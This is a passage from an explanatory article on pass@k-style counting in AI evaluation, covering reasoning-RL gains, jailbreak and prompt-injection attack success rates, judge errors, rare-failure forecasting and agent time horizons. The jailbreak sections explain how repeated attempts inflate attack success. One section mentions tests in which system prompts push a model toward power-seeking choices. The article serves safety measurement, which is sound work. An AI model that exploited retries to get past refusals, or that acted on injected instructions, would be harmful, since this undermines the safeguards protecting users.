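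Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined the two methods. In each of three rounds, they used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what the model could solve, showed it a stronger model's solutions to about 20 problems near that limit, and then applied reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every k.

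Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used reinforcement learning alone to train an agent to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the base model solved 77 within 64 attempts and the trained agent solved 81. Their scores were almost equal at k = 1, and the gap grew with k. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, both solved 84.

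The four-question gain is weak evidence because the agent gained five questions and lost one. If training had no effect on which questions were solvable, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. There is stronger evidence that reinforcement training did better than imitation. An agent trained to imitate expert searches on the same training questions solved only 73. The reinforcement-trained agent solved nine questions that the imitation agent could not, and the imitation agent solved one that the reinforcement-trained agent could not. Imitation reduced the number of solvable questions here but increased it in Yang's experiment.

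Reinforcement learning can also make long problems solvable by improving the individual steps. Success rates multiply across steps, as they do across tokens in exact-match scoring, so raising the success rate on each of five steps from 30% to 70% raises success on the whole problem from 0.24% to 17%. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models only on single steps in invented systems of algebra and tested them on problems with two to five steps. The models solved problems they could not solve before, and their success on a whole problem closely followed the product of their success rates on its steps.

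Wang and colleagues regard this as a new capability. They treat a model as unable to solve a problem if its success rate is below about 2.3%, roughly the highest rate still plausible after 128 straight failures. But a base model with a success rate of 0.24% would have a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and a 91% chance in 1,000. A tester who allowed 1,000 attempts would probably conclude that the base model could already solve it.

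## Attack success rates counted in different ways

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud. Safety testers try to get past these refusals (jailbreaking) and report an *attack success rate* (ASR). ASR is usually the share of harmful requests that succeeded, not the share of attempts. A tester may make hundreds of attempts at each request, so someone has to decide how to combine them into one result.

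Suppose a tester tries two jailbreaking methods once each on ten requests. Method A works on six requests and method B works on the other four. The tester could report any of these figures:

- 50%, the share of all attempts that succeeded
- 60%, the share of requests on which the better method succeeded
- 100%, the share of requests on which at least one method succeeded.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) lists many such counting rules and notes that published papers use the name "Top-1" for both the second and the third. These two rules differ only in the order of aggregation. Averaging over requests and then taking the better method gives 60%, while taking the better result on each request and then averaging gives 100%. As with the thresholds in image segmentation, choosing separately for each request can never give a lower score than making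 one choice for all requests.

The same choice arises when a tester repeats one method. The tester can score each request on a single attempt, or count it as a success if any of k attempts succeeds. The second rate is pass@k applied to harmful requests, so a high score is bad.

### One response against 392

In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared a new jailbreaking method with an established one on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported an ASR of 0.89 for the new method and 0.31 for the established one, and concluded that the new method was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the two figures count different things. For the new method, Huang and colleagues collected 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the request counted as a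 success if a judge (here another program) found that response harmful. For the established method, they collected one response per request.

A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the new method could score close to 1 even if it rarely worked on any single try. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for the other.

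This doesn't show that the established method is better. Collecting 392 responses to each request and counting any success would leave its score at 0.31 if each request always succeeds or always fails, but would raise it to almost 1 if every request has a 31% chance of success. The established method produces 500 successive versions of each request, and Huang and colleagues used only the last. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would count a success on any of 392 of those versions.

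### When the average stays flat and the any-success rate rises

Huang and colleagues had also concluded that some of the 49 settings make a model more vulnerable. To test this, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 100 requests but collected 49 responses to each request under every setting. They could then calculate both counts for each setting from the same responses.

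On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings, changing only at the highest levels of randomness. The any-of-49 rate rose as randomness increased. Under the more random settings, many requests that had almost always failed began to succeed occasionally, while many others succeeded less often. These changes largely offset each other in the one-attempt rate, but the any-of-49 rate rose because a single success is enough for a request to count.

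The figures below are invented to show how this can happen with 100 requests.

| | Low randomness | High randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on each of 20 requests | 100% | 80% |
| Chance of success on each of the other 80 | 0% | 5% |
| One-attempt ASR | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Any-of-49 ASR | 0.20 | 0.94 |

A tester who reports the one-attempt rate would conclude that added randomness is harmless, while one who reports the any-of-49 rate for the same responses would conclude that the randomness removes most of the model's protection.

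Chouldechova and colleagues describe the change as an increase in entropy, because success probabilities that had been bunched near zero spread over more values. In this example, the variance of those probabilities falls from 0.16 to 0.09 because the easy requests become harder and the hard ones easier. The any-success curve is concave, so making the requests more alike raises the average any-success rate even when the mean success rate stays the same.

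The pattern was less clear on the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, where the one-attempt rate also rose noticeably at more random settings.

### Asking the same question again

If any success among repeated attempts counts, much of a jailbreaking method's score may come from the number of attempts. Sending the plain request the same number of times, with no jailbreak, tests this. Chouldechova and colleagues did so on Llama 2 7B Chat with 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 methods. With 50 responses per request, sampled at a very random setting, the plain requests had an ASR of 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88 ± 0.04 with about 50 attempts per request, and most of the others had scored below 0.6.

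Chouldechova and colleagues could not use the same judge as the earlier study, so they caution that the 0.83 and the 0.88 are not directly comparable, though they expect the two judges to agree on most responses. They also question whether the requests were harmful enough to test safety. They found that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly break the relevant policy in one case, arguably in seven and not at all in two. The earlier study had reported a one-attempt ASR of 0.31 for the plain requests on this model, which is high for a model that the study ranked among the safest.

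In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found a larger contrast with 50 more plainly harmful requests. When they sent each request to Llama 2 7B once, without a jailbreak, none succeeded according to any of three judges. When they sent each one 100 times, half succeeded at least once according to the strictest judge. These results are compatible because a small test can easily miss a low success rate. If every request had a 1% chance of success, trying each one once would produce no successes 61% of the time.

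The number of attempts may also have reversed a ranking in the same study. On another model, Vicuna 7B, a method called rewriting scored 64% with up to 25 responses per request, and one called DeepInception scored 32% with a single response. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each method at most five responses, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. Rewriting also went from five separate searches per request to one, so the number of responses was not the only change. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment, so they don't claim that the differences are statistically significant.

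### Matching the count to the threat

The one-attempt rate suits a developer worried about casual users, most of whom will ask once and give up if the model refuses. If 10,000 such users each make one harmful request similar to those in the test, a one-attempt rate of 2% means about 200 harmful responses.

The any-success rate is more relevant for a persistent adversary, who needs only one working answer and can often retry with little effort. It matters even more for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. If the agent sends a user's files to a stranger once, behaving well on other occasions does not undo the leak.

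The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested repeated hijacking attempts on an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the average success rate over five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. CAISI concludes that counting several attempts may estimate risk more realistically where attackers can try repeatedly. It also recommends reporting each task separately, because an average gives sending a harmless email as much weight as running a malicious program.

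The number of attempts should reflect what an attacker could do. If a company blocks accounts after ten suspicious requests, an any-of-10 rate may be a reasonable guide, although an attacker with many accounts would get more tries. An any-of-392 rate describes an attacker whom the company would normally have stopped. Very large counts also make systems hard to compare. If attacks have a uniform success rate of 1% per attempt against one model and 5% against another, the rates differ fivefold on one attempt, but both models have any-of-392 rates of 98% or more.

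The danger also depends on whether the attacker can recognise a success. Someone seeking dangerous technical instructions might receive one correct answer among 99 wrong ones and be unable to tell which is correct. The any-success rate then overstates the danger, just as pass@k overstates a coding model's usefulness to someone without good tests. In a prompt injection, the attacker does not need to identify the successful attempt, because the agent carries out the injected instructions itself.

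Some developers publish more than one count because the appropriate one depends on the attacker. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one strong prompt-injection attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 shows a similar rise for an agent that operates a graphical interface. Without safeguards, according to VentureBeat, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, compared with 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

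Anthropic tested the later Claude Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments, with ten attack attempts in each. According to VentureBeat, the company reported both the share of all attempts that succeeded and the share of environments where at least one did. Newer models may resist attacks better. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark.

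When a developer publishes only the average over attempts, a reader can still bound the any-success rate. If the average is r and there were k attempts per request, the any-success rate must lie between r and k × r, or 100% if that is lower. It equals r if the same requests succeed every time, and k × r if no request succeeds more than once.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how wide these limits can be. To test whether a malicious user could lead an agent into harmful actions, Reflection AI ran ten simulated conversations in each scenario and averaged the results. The harmful share was 14.5% for its own model, Beam, and 4.4% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If each scenario's average included all ten conversations, the any-of-10 rate would be between 14.5% and 100% for Beam and between 4.4% and 44% for DeepSeek. By these averages, DeepSeek is safer against a single attempt,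 but they don't determine which model is safer against ten.

Evaluations also differ in what they count as one attempt. Each of these conversations could include up to 15 messages from the simulated user, and one harmful step could make the whole conversation a failure even if the model refused later. The 14.5% is therefore an average over conversations, but within each conversation it is close to a count of whether any step succeeded.

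### How judge errors accumulate

Few testers can read every response, so they usually rely on a judge, either a simple program or another language model. A *false positive* occurs when the judge marks a harmless response as a success. If each harmless response independently has probability f of being a false positive, a request that never really succeeds will still count as a success in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. This is the pass@k formula with the judge's false positive rate in place of the success rate.

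| False positives per harmless response | 1 response | 50 responses | 392 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 39.5% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 92% | nearly 100% |

Nguyen and colleagues use the middle case, a 1% error rate over 50 responses, as an illustration. A judge that is 99% accurate on harmless responses would be reliable for a one-attempt ASR, but with 50 attempts it could give a perfectly safe model an ASR of almost 40%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports judges' false-positive rates separately from their accuracy because false positives directly inflate ASR.

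Real mistakes are rarely independent, which can reduce the inflation. If a judge wrongly marks every response to 1% of requests as harmful and makes no errors on the rest, its false-positive rate is 1%, but extra attempts add no errors. Missed successes usually matter less as attempts increase. If a judge independently misses each harmful response with 30% probability, it has about a 0.2% chance of missing all five harmful responses to one request.

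When plain requests were repeated 100 times on Llama 2 7B, the ASR varied widely between judges. With one response per request, all three judges gave an ASR of zero. With 100 responses, a judge that only looked for refusal phrases gave 100%, a trained classifier gave 80%, and a language model following detailed instructions gave 50%. One researcher's informal reading gave about 42%. Some responses counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request, which included no refusal but would not have helped anyone do harm.

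*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a larger check, in which people reviewed 6,642 responses that an automated judge had marked as harmful and agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them (22%). (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses, but its description of the ratings supports these counts.) The responses came from attacks on four open-weight models. The sample included only responses the judge had flagged, so it does not show how many harmful responses the judge missed.

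The study then corrected each method's ASR by multiplying it by the share of flagged responses that were actually harmful. In one comparison, the method with the highest ASR before correction had the lowest after it. That method can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives the judge many chances to flag a harmless response by mistake.

This correction fits a tester who stops at the first flagged response. If each flagged response has a 20% chance of being really harmful, ten independent ones give an 89% chance that at least one is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore advises testers to collect several flagged responses per request. The benefit will be smaller where the judge keeps making the same mistake, and adding more judges may not help, because on some requests the study's judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

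Judge errors can also make equally safe models appear to differ. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give harmful responses to half of the requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured ASRs are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply that the judge detects 76% of the first model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. If the tester allowed five attempts and the judge's errors were independent, a request that both models always refused would count as a successful attack 58% of the time for the first model and 83% for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each model and jailbreaking method. Nguyen and colleagues add that a tester who counts an attack as successful if any attempt succeeds should check the judge on the whole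 procedure, including how it selects among responses, because accuracy on single responses is not enough.

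## Forecasting rare failures from an average curve

Suppose two AI systems each fail once in 1,000 queries on average. System A fails at that rate on every kind of query. System B fails 10% of the time on 1% of the kinds and never on the rest. A tester tries 100 kinds of query 1,000 times each.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in 100,000 queries | 100 | 100 |
| Kinds of query that fail at least once | 63% | 1% |
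| Share of the risk in kinds that fail at least once in the first 50 tries | 5% | 99.5% |

The first row measures expected harm, if every failure does the same damage and users send each kind of query equally often. The second row measures coverage, the number of kinds of query affected. Coverage matters to a developer who has to fix each kind separately, and to users who keep sending the same kind. The third row shows why coverage affects testing. Testing each kind 50 times will almost certainly expose system B's one bad kind, and blocking it removes all the risk. The same test on system A exposes about five kinds, and blocking them removes only 5% of the risk.

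The coverage figures come from applying the pass@k formula to failures on each kind of query, then averaging over kinds. Averaging the failure rates first would give 63% for both systems. A developer who can run 1,000 tries may want to know what would happen after a million. The obvious method is to extend the average curve, but whether this works depends on how failure rates differ between kinds of query.

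### How exponentials average to a power law

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, address a puzzle about repeated attempts. For a problem with success rate p, the chance that k attempts all fail, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially, because each extra attempt multiplies it by the same factor. With p = 0.01, it is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. But in two experiments from 2024, one by Bradley Brown and colleagues on mathematics and coding and one by John Hughes and colleagues on jailbreaking, the benchmark average followed a power law:

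−ln(average pass@k) ≈ a · k^(−b).

Once a model has solved nearly all the problems, the left-hand side is almost equal to the share still unsolved. If b is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts only halves that share.

The explanation lies in how p varies between problems. Let f(p) be the density of success rates across the benchmark, and suppose that near zero it behaves like C · p^(b−1). The density is then level near zero if b is 1, and rises steeply towards zero if b is less than 1. The unsolved share after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over this density. For large k, it simplifies in three steps:

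1. The model has almost certainly solved any problem with p well above 1/k. Only very small values of p matter, and for those (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk).
2. The average is therefore close to the integral of C · p^(b−1) · e^(−pk). Substituting z = pk turns this into C · k^(−b) times the integral of z^(b−1) · e^(−z) from zero to infinity.
3. That last integral does not depend on k. It is the gamma function, Γ(b), so the unsolved share is approximately C · Γ(b) · k^(−b).

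The problems still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/k, and their number shrinks only as a power of k. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions, an average that follows a power law with exponent b implies a density that behaves like p^(b−1) near zero.

If success rates are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)^k is exactly 1/(k + 1). The table compares this with two other sets of problems.

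| Attempts | Unsolved if p is 0.5 on every problem | Unsolved if p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Unsolved if p is spread evenly from 0.01 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.2% | 10% | 9.1% |
| 99 | effectively 0 | 1% | 0.37% |
| 999 | effectively 0 | 0.1% | 0.000004% |

A tester who averaged the success rates before applying the formula would also get the second column for the even spread from 0 to 1. The last column leaves out the hardest 1% of problems, which brings back exponential decay, because the exact average becomes 0.99^(k+1) / (0.99 · (k + 1)). The two spreads leave similar shares unsolved after nine attempts, but after 999 the shares differ by a factor of more than 20,000.

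Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on data from the two earlier experiments. In one, seven sizes of the Pythia model each made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. In the other, versions of Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama 3 faced up to 10,000 jailbreaking attempts for each of 159 harmful requests. The failure curve for each problem or request fell exponentially. For nearly all the models, the success rates were also concentrated near zero, as predicted.

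The exponent b rose from 0.19 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.37 for the largest, and ranged from 0.26 to 0.49 for text jailbreaks. The fitted curve for the largest Pythia model gives a pass rate of 1.6% with one attempt, 47% with 100 and 87% with 10,000. The curve for the smallest gives only 26% with 10,000. The proof applies in the limit where almost nothing remains unsolved, so the smallest model's exponent may be a poor guide to its hardest problems.

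Llama 3 8B was an exception. Its attack success rate rose faster than any power law because every request succeeded within the attempt limit and none had a low enough success rate to slow the average. The curve for any finite benchmark must also eventually depart from a power law. Either the hardest solvable problem dominates and the average failure rate falls exponentially, or the failure rate levels off because the model can never solve some of the problems.

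Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two explanations for this distribution of success rates: benchmark designers deliberately choose problems with a range of difficulty, and researchers pay more attention to tidy patterns such as power laws.

### Averaged learning curves in psychology

Psychologists had faced the same question about human learning. Many of them believed that performance improves as a power of practice time, while others found exponential curves when they looked at individuals. *Power laws of learning and forgetting*, a 2011 paper by Murre and Chessa, showed mathematically how both could be right. Suppose a student's chance of making an error after study time t is e^(−μt), where μ is the student's learning rate. If learning rates follow a gamma distribution with shape a and scale b, the average over students is exactly

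average error = (1 + bt)^(−a),

which is a power function.

Only the gamma distribution gives exactly this curve, but others come close. Murre and Chessa compared a gamma, a uniform and a half-normal distribution (the right half of a bell curve), choosing parameters so that all three averages approach 1/t. The distributions look very different, and the uniform one, unlike the gamma, has a maximum learning rate. But at t = 100, the average error is 1.00% for the uniform and 0.99% for the gamma. In simulated experiments with 20 learning sessions and more than a few students, a power function fitted the average better than an exponential did, even though every student's curve was exponential.

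Real data often show the same effect. In 2000, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort reanalysed 40 data sets covering 475 people, and an exponential described learning better than a power function in more than 80% of individual cases. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* reports a similar result for memory of information from the sense of balance. For individuals, the error of the best power function was on average 31% greater than that of the best exponential. When the researchers fitted each function to all 921 data points together, the difference was negligible.

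A power law in the average does not prove that the individual curves are exponential, because simulations have produced power-like averages from other shapes too. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analysed 25,280 individual curves of 500 measurements each and found that several power laws joined end to end described them better than a single one. Performance typically dropped briefly at each join and then rose above its earlier level, which averaging over people can hide. Evans, Brown and colleagues, in *Refining the Law of Practice*, agree that averaging produced the original power law, but point out that the exponential and the power function both assume steadily diminishing gains, which some learners clearly don't show.

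An average curve can still describe a group. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* reports one for Chinese pupils, whose average accuracy rose from 0.656 on the first practice of a musical pitch to 0.727 on the thirtieth. The paper presents the curve as a summary of the population rather than a law for each learner. It also recalculates the curve using only the cases with at least 30 repetitions, because otherwise a change in who was still practising could look like learning.

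The exponential is easier to justify for language models than for students. A student remembers earlier attempts, but a model that starts afresh each time has the same chance of success on every attempt at a problem. A tester can also repeat one problem thousands of times and check its curve directly. Mixing tasks with different risks can also make an AI agent's risk of failure appear to fall during long tasks, even if the risk within each task is constant.

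### Fitting the success rates before averaging

Forecasters usually calculate average pass@k for the values of k they can measure, plot it on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line, so they average before they extrapolate. Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of p across problems, apply the pass@k formula to each value of p in that distribution, and only then average.

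Many problems have no recorded successes. A problem with a success probability of p = 0.001 per attempt has a 90% chance of showing none in 100 attempts, and treating p as zero would imply that the model can never solve it. The distribution-first estimator places p for these problems somewhere below 1/100 and fits a smooth distribution that puts the observed share of problems in that range.

On synthetic data with a known exponent, the new method's relative error was about a tenth of the straight-line method's. Equivalently, it needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation for the same accuracy. With all the real data, the two methods agreed closely on the mathematics problems and less closely on the jailbreaks. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect the agreement was weaker on the jailbreaks because requests in that experiment were not retried once they had succeeded.

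Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, a paper with several of the same authors, found a bias in that estimator. It sorts the measured success rates into bins of unequal width, and this puts too much weight near zero. As a result, it consistently underestimated pass@k for large k. The new version skips the bins and works directly with the number of successes s in n attempts at each problem. It assumes that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Then

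probability of s successes = C(n, s) · B(s + α, n − s + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, a standard integral. The forecaster picks the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. The forecast is

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β),

and its power-law exponent is α. Setting both parameters to 1 gives the uniform distribution, and the unsolved share is again 1/(k + 1).

Kazdan and colleagues also changed how testers divide attempts among problems. For large k, it hardly matters whether p is 0.25 or 0.75, since the model will almost certainly solve the problem either way. Their procedure therefore always tries the problem with the fewest successes so far and, if several are tied, the one with the fewest attempts. In a simplified version of the estimation task, they prove that the ideal number of attempts on a problem is proportional to √(p · (1 − p)^(2k−1)). This is highest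 at p = 1/(2k), so a forecast for 1,000 attempts depends most on problems that the model solves about once in 2,000 attempts.

The test compared the forecasts with the results of 10,000 real attempts at each of roughly 100 to 200 problems, drawn from sets of programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests. The new method came closest to the true values across models and datasets for k up to 1,000. The straight-line method often predicted pass rates above 100%. It treats the estimates for different k as independent and equally precise, although they come from the same attempts and have different margins of error. It was unclear from the real data how much the new way of choosing problems contributed. In simulations, it helped most when a few very hard problems were mixed with many easy ones.

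### What the exponent means for a testing budget

The exponent also affects how a tester should divide attempts among problems. A problem with success chance p takes 1/p attempts to solve on average. The mean of 1/p over a density like p^(α−1) is infinite whenever α is 1 or less, as it was for every fitted model in the two experiments. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) shows that if α is below 1 and the tester stays with each problem until the model solves it, the number of problems solved grows only as the budget to the power α. With α = 0.3, a tenfold increase in the budget about doubles the number solved.

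Meir and colleagues recommend attempting each problem once, dropping it if solved and sending it to the back of the queue if not. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01. Staying with each problem until it is solved takes an average of 2 attempts for the first kind and 100 for the second, or 51 overall. Moving on after every failure solves one problem every 3.9 attempts (1/0.255) on average, as long as untried problems remain. Since 51 is the average of 1/p and 3.9 is 1 divided by the average of p, moving on is at least as fast by Jensen's inequality. The advantage shrinks once only hard problems are left. The queue also lets testers estimate α with fewer attempts when they can't make many at every problem.

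Training can change the exponent. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) varied how strongly reinforcement learning weighted problems of different difficulty. Models learned fastest from the easier problems, which flattened the pass@k curve. Concentrating on problems with success rates of 25% to 40% gave the highest pass@100. A forecast made before such training may therefore fail afterwards. Decugis and colleagues call their fitted exponent an "effective slope" because it describes only the range of k they measured and may not match the tail.

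### What a limited test cannot rule out

If n independent attempts produce no failures, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 attempts without a failure, a rate of 3 in 10,000 is still plausible, and at that rate a billion queries would produce 300,000 failures. For the same reason, Kazdan and colleagues could not check success rates below 1 in 10,000. They point out that leading developers need forecasts for values of k several orders of magnitude larger than theirs.

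Any forecast beyond the data therefore depends on an assumed shape for the tail. In the uniform example, removing the hardest 1% of problems lowers the unsolved share after nine attempts from 10% to 9.1%. With 128 problems, the standard error of that share is about 2.6 points, so a tester could not tell the two cases apart, but their forecasts for 999 attempts differ by a factor of more than 20,000. More data would not necessarily correct a wrong shape. Kazdan and colleagues prove that their forecast converges to the forecast given by the best-fitting beta distribution, which may differ from the true one.

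A beta distribution also assumes that no success rate is exactly zero, so it predicts that every task will succeed given enough attempts. That may be wrong for the mathematics problems that ProRL still failed after thousands of attempts. For jailbreaks, the same assumption makes the forecast too pessimistic if the model would refuse some requests no matter how many times an attacker tried.

Real attempts may not be independent, either. An attacker can study a refusal and rewrite the request, and a coding agent can read an error message before trying again. If they learn from failures, p rises with each attempt and the formula underestimates their eventual success. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such methods.

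### Forecasts at deployment scale

The requests least likely to succeed determine how the average behaves after many attempts, because most of the others have already succeeded by then. A developer worried about the first harmful response after release needs to study the queries most likely to cause one, which are at the opposite end of the distribution. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the ten riskiest queries in a small test to forecast how the highest risk would grow with the number of queries.

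They tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their baseline fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries instead of extrapolating from the riskiest ten. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Average error, riskiest ten queries | Average error, baseline |
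|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a harmful output on any one query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output if each query is sent once | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest probability, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the average error of 1.7 powers of ten covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. These misses mostly involve tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

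Jones and colleagues avoided part of the sampling problem by calculating the probability of one specific harmful sentence directly from the model's token probabilities. This can detect rates far too low to find by sampling, but it misses responses that give the same instructions in different words. In a smaller test, they sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability of the word appearing would exceed 50%.

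They also forecast how often different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability any prompt would produce were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller when no prompt in the small test had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. In those cases the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline.

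The simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times larger than the tests, while popular models receive billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. They did not test what happens when users find new applications or attackers adapt.

A forecast of how often a behaviour will occur also doesn't show what the behaviour will look like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating realistic examples of a rare behaviour before release. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model until the behaviour appears and then fine-tunes a copy on the examples it collects. But very rare behaviours require a huge number of samples. If one appears once in a million responses, collecting 100 examples takes about 100 million responses.

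## Time horizons of AI agents

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, summarises an agent's ability as a *time horizon*, the task length at which the agent's fitted success rate equals a chosen level, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes. The horizons of leading agents have doubled every few months, and METR's chart of this growth is one of the best-known measures of AI progress. But two tasks that each take an expert an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. A tester can report the success rate on a task of typical difficulty for its length, or average the success rates of all tasks of that length.

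### How METR calculates a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, and a research note by Alexander Barry for METR (2026) gives the formulas. The calculation for one agent has four steps:

1. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task against the clock. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's human time, t.
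2. The agent attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and METR scores each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results from all the tasks, 228 in the suite it used for most of 2026: success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). Tasks from large families of similar tasks get less weight.
4. The 50% horizon is h, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A larger β means a steeper curve. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if β is 0.5, it is a sixteenth.

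The geometric mean in the first step suits a curve that depends on the logarithm of time, but it leaves out people who tried and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that accounting for failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

A model's time horizon also depends on which people are timed. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, applied the same kind of curve to problems from a mathematical programming website, but used the geometric mean of the five fastest recorded solving times as the human time for each problem. The best models had 50% horizons of roughly 2.5 to 4.3 hours. These horizons are not directly comparable with METR's, because a problem that takes the five fastest people on a public leaderboard an hour is harder than a task that takes a METR contractor an hour.

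When METR (2026) released the 228-task suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on this suite, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Its 80% horizon was only about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6.

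Such a shallow curve partly reflects failures on very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on a one-minute task, so a few failures there make it fit much worse, and the fitted curve becomes flatter. Barry showed this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

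METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this suite. In November 2026 it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

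### A typical task or an average over tasks

The difference between the two orders is easiest to see on the log-odds scale, where a success rate p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)). A 50% rate becomes 0 and a 90% rate becomes about 2.2. Adding 3 to the log-odds multiplies the odds of success by about 20.

Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on a task of typical difficulty for its length, but half the tasks of that length are 3 units easier and half are 3 units harder. Its average success rate across those tasks is 65%. The table repeats the calculation for two other starting points.

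| Success on a typical task | Success on the easier half | Success on the harder half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.4% | 30.9% | 65% |
| 50% | 95.3% | 4.7% | 50% |
| 10% | 69.1% | 0.6% | 35% |

The spread in difficulty pulls high success rates down and low ones up. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the logistic curve is concave above 50% and convex below it. A rate of 90%, for example, can fall much further than it can rise. At 50% the two effects cancel if the spread is symmetric. The order of aggregation therefore has little effect on the 50% horizon but can have a large effect on the 80% horizon.

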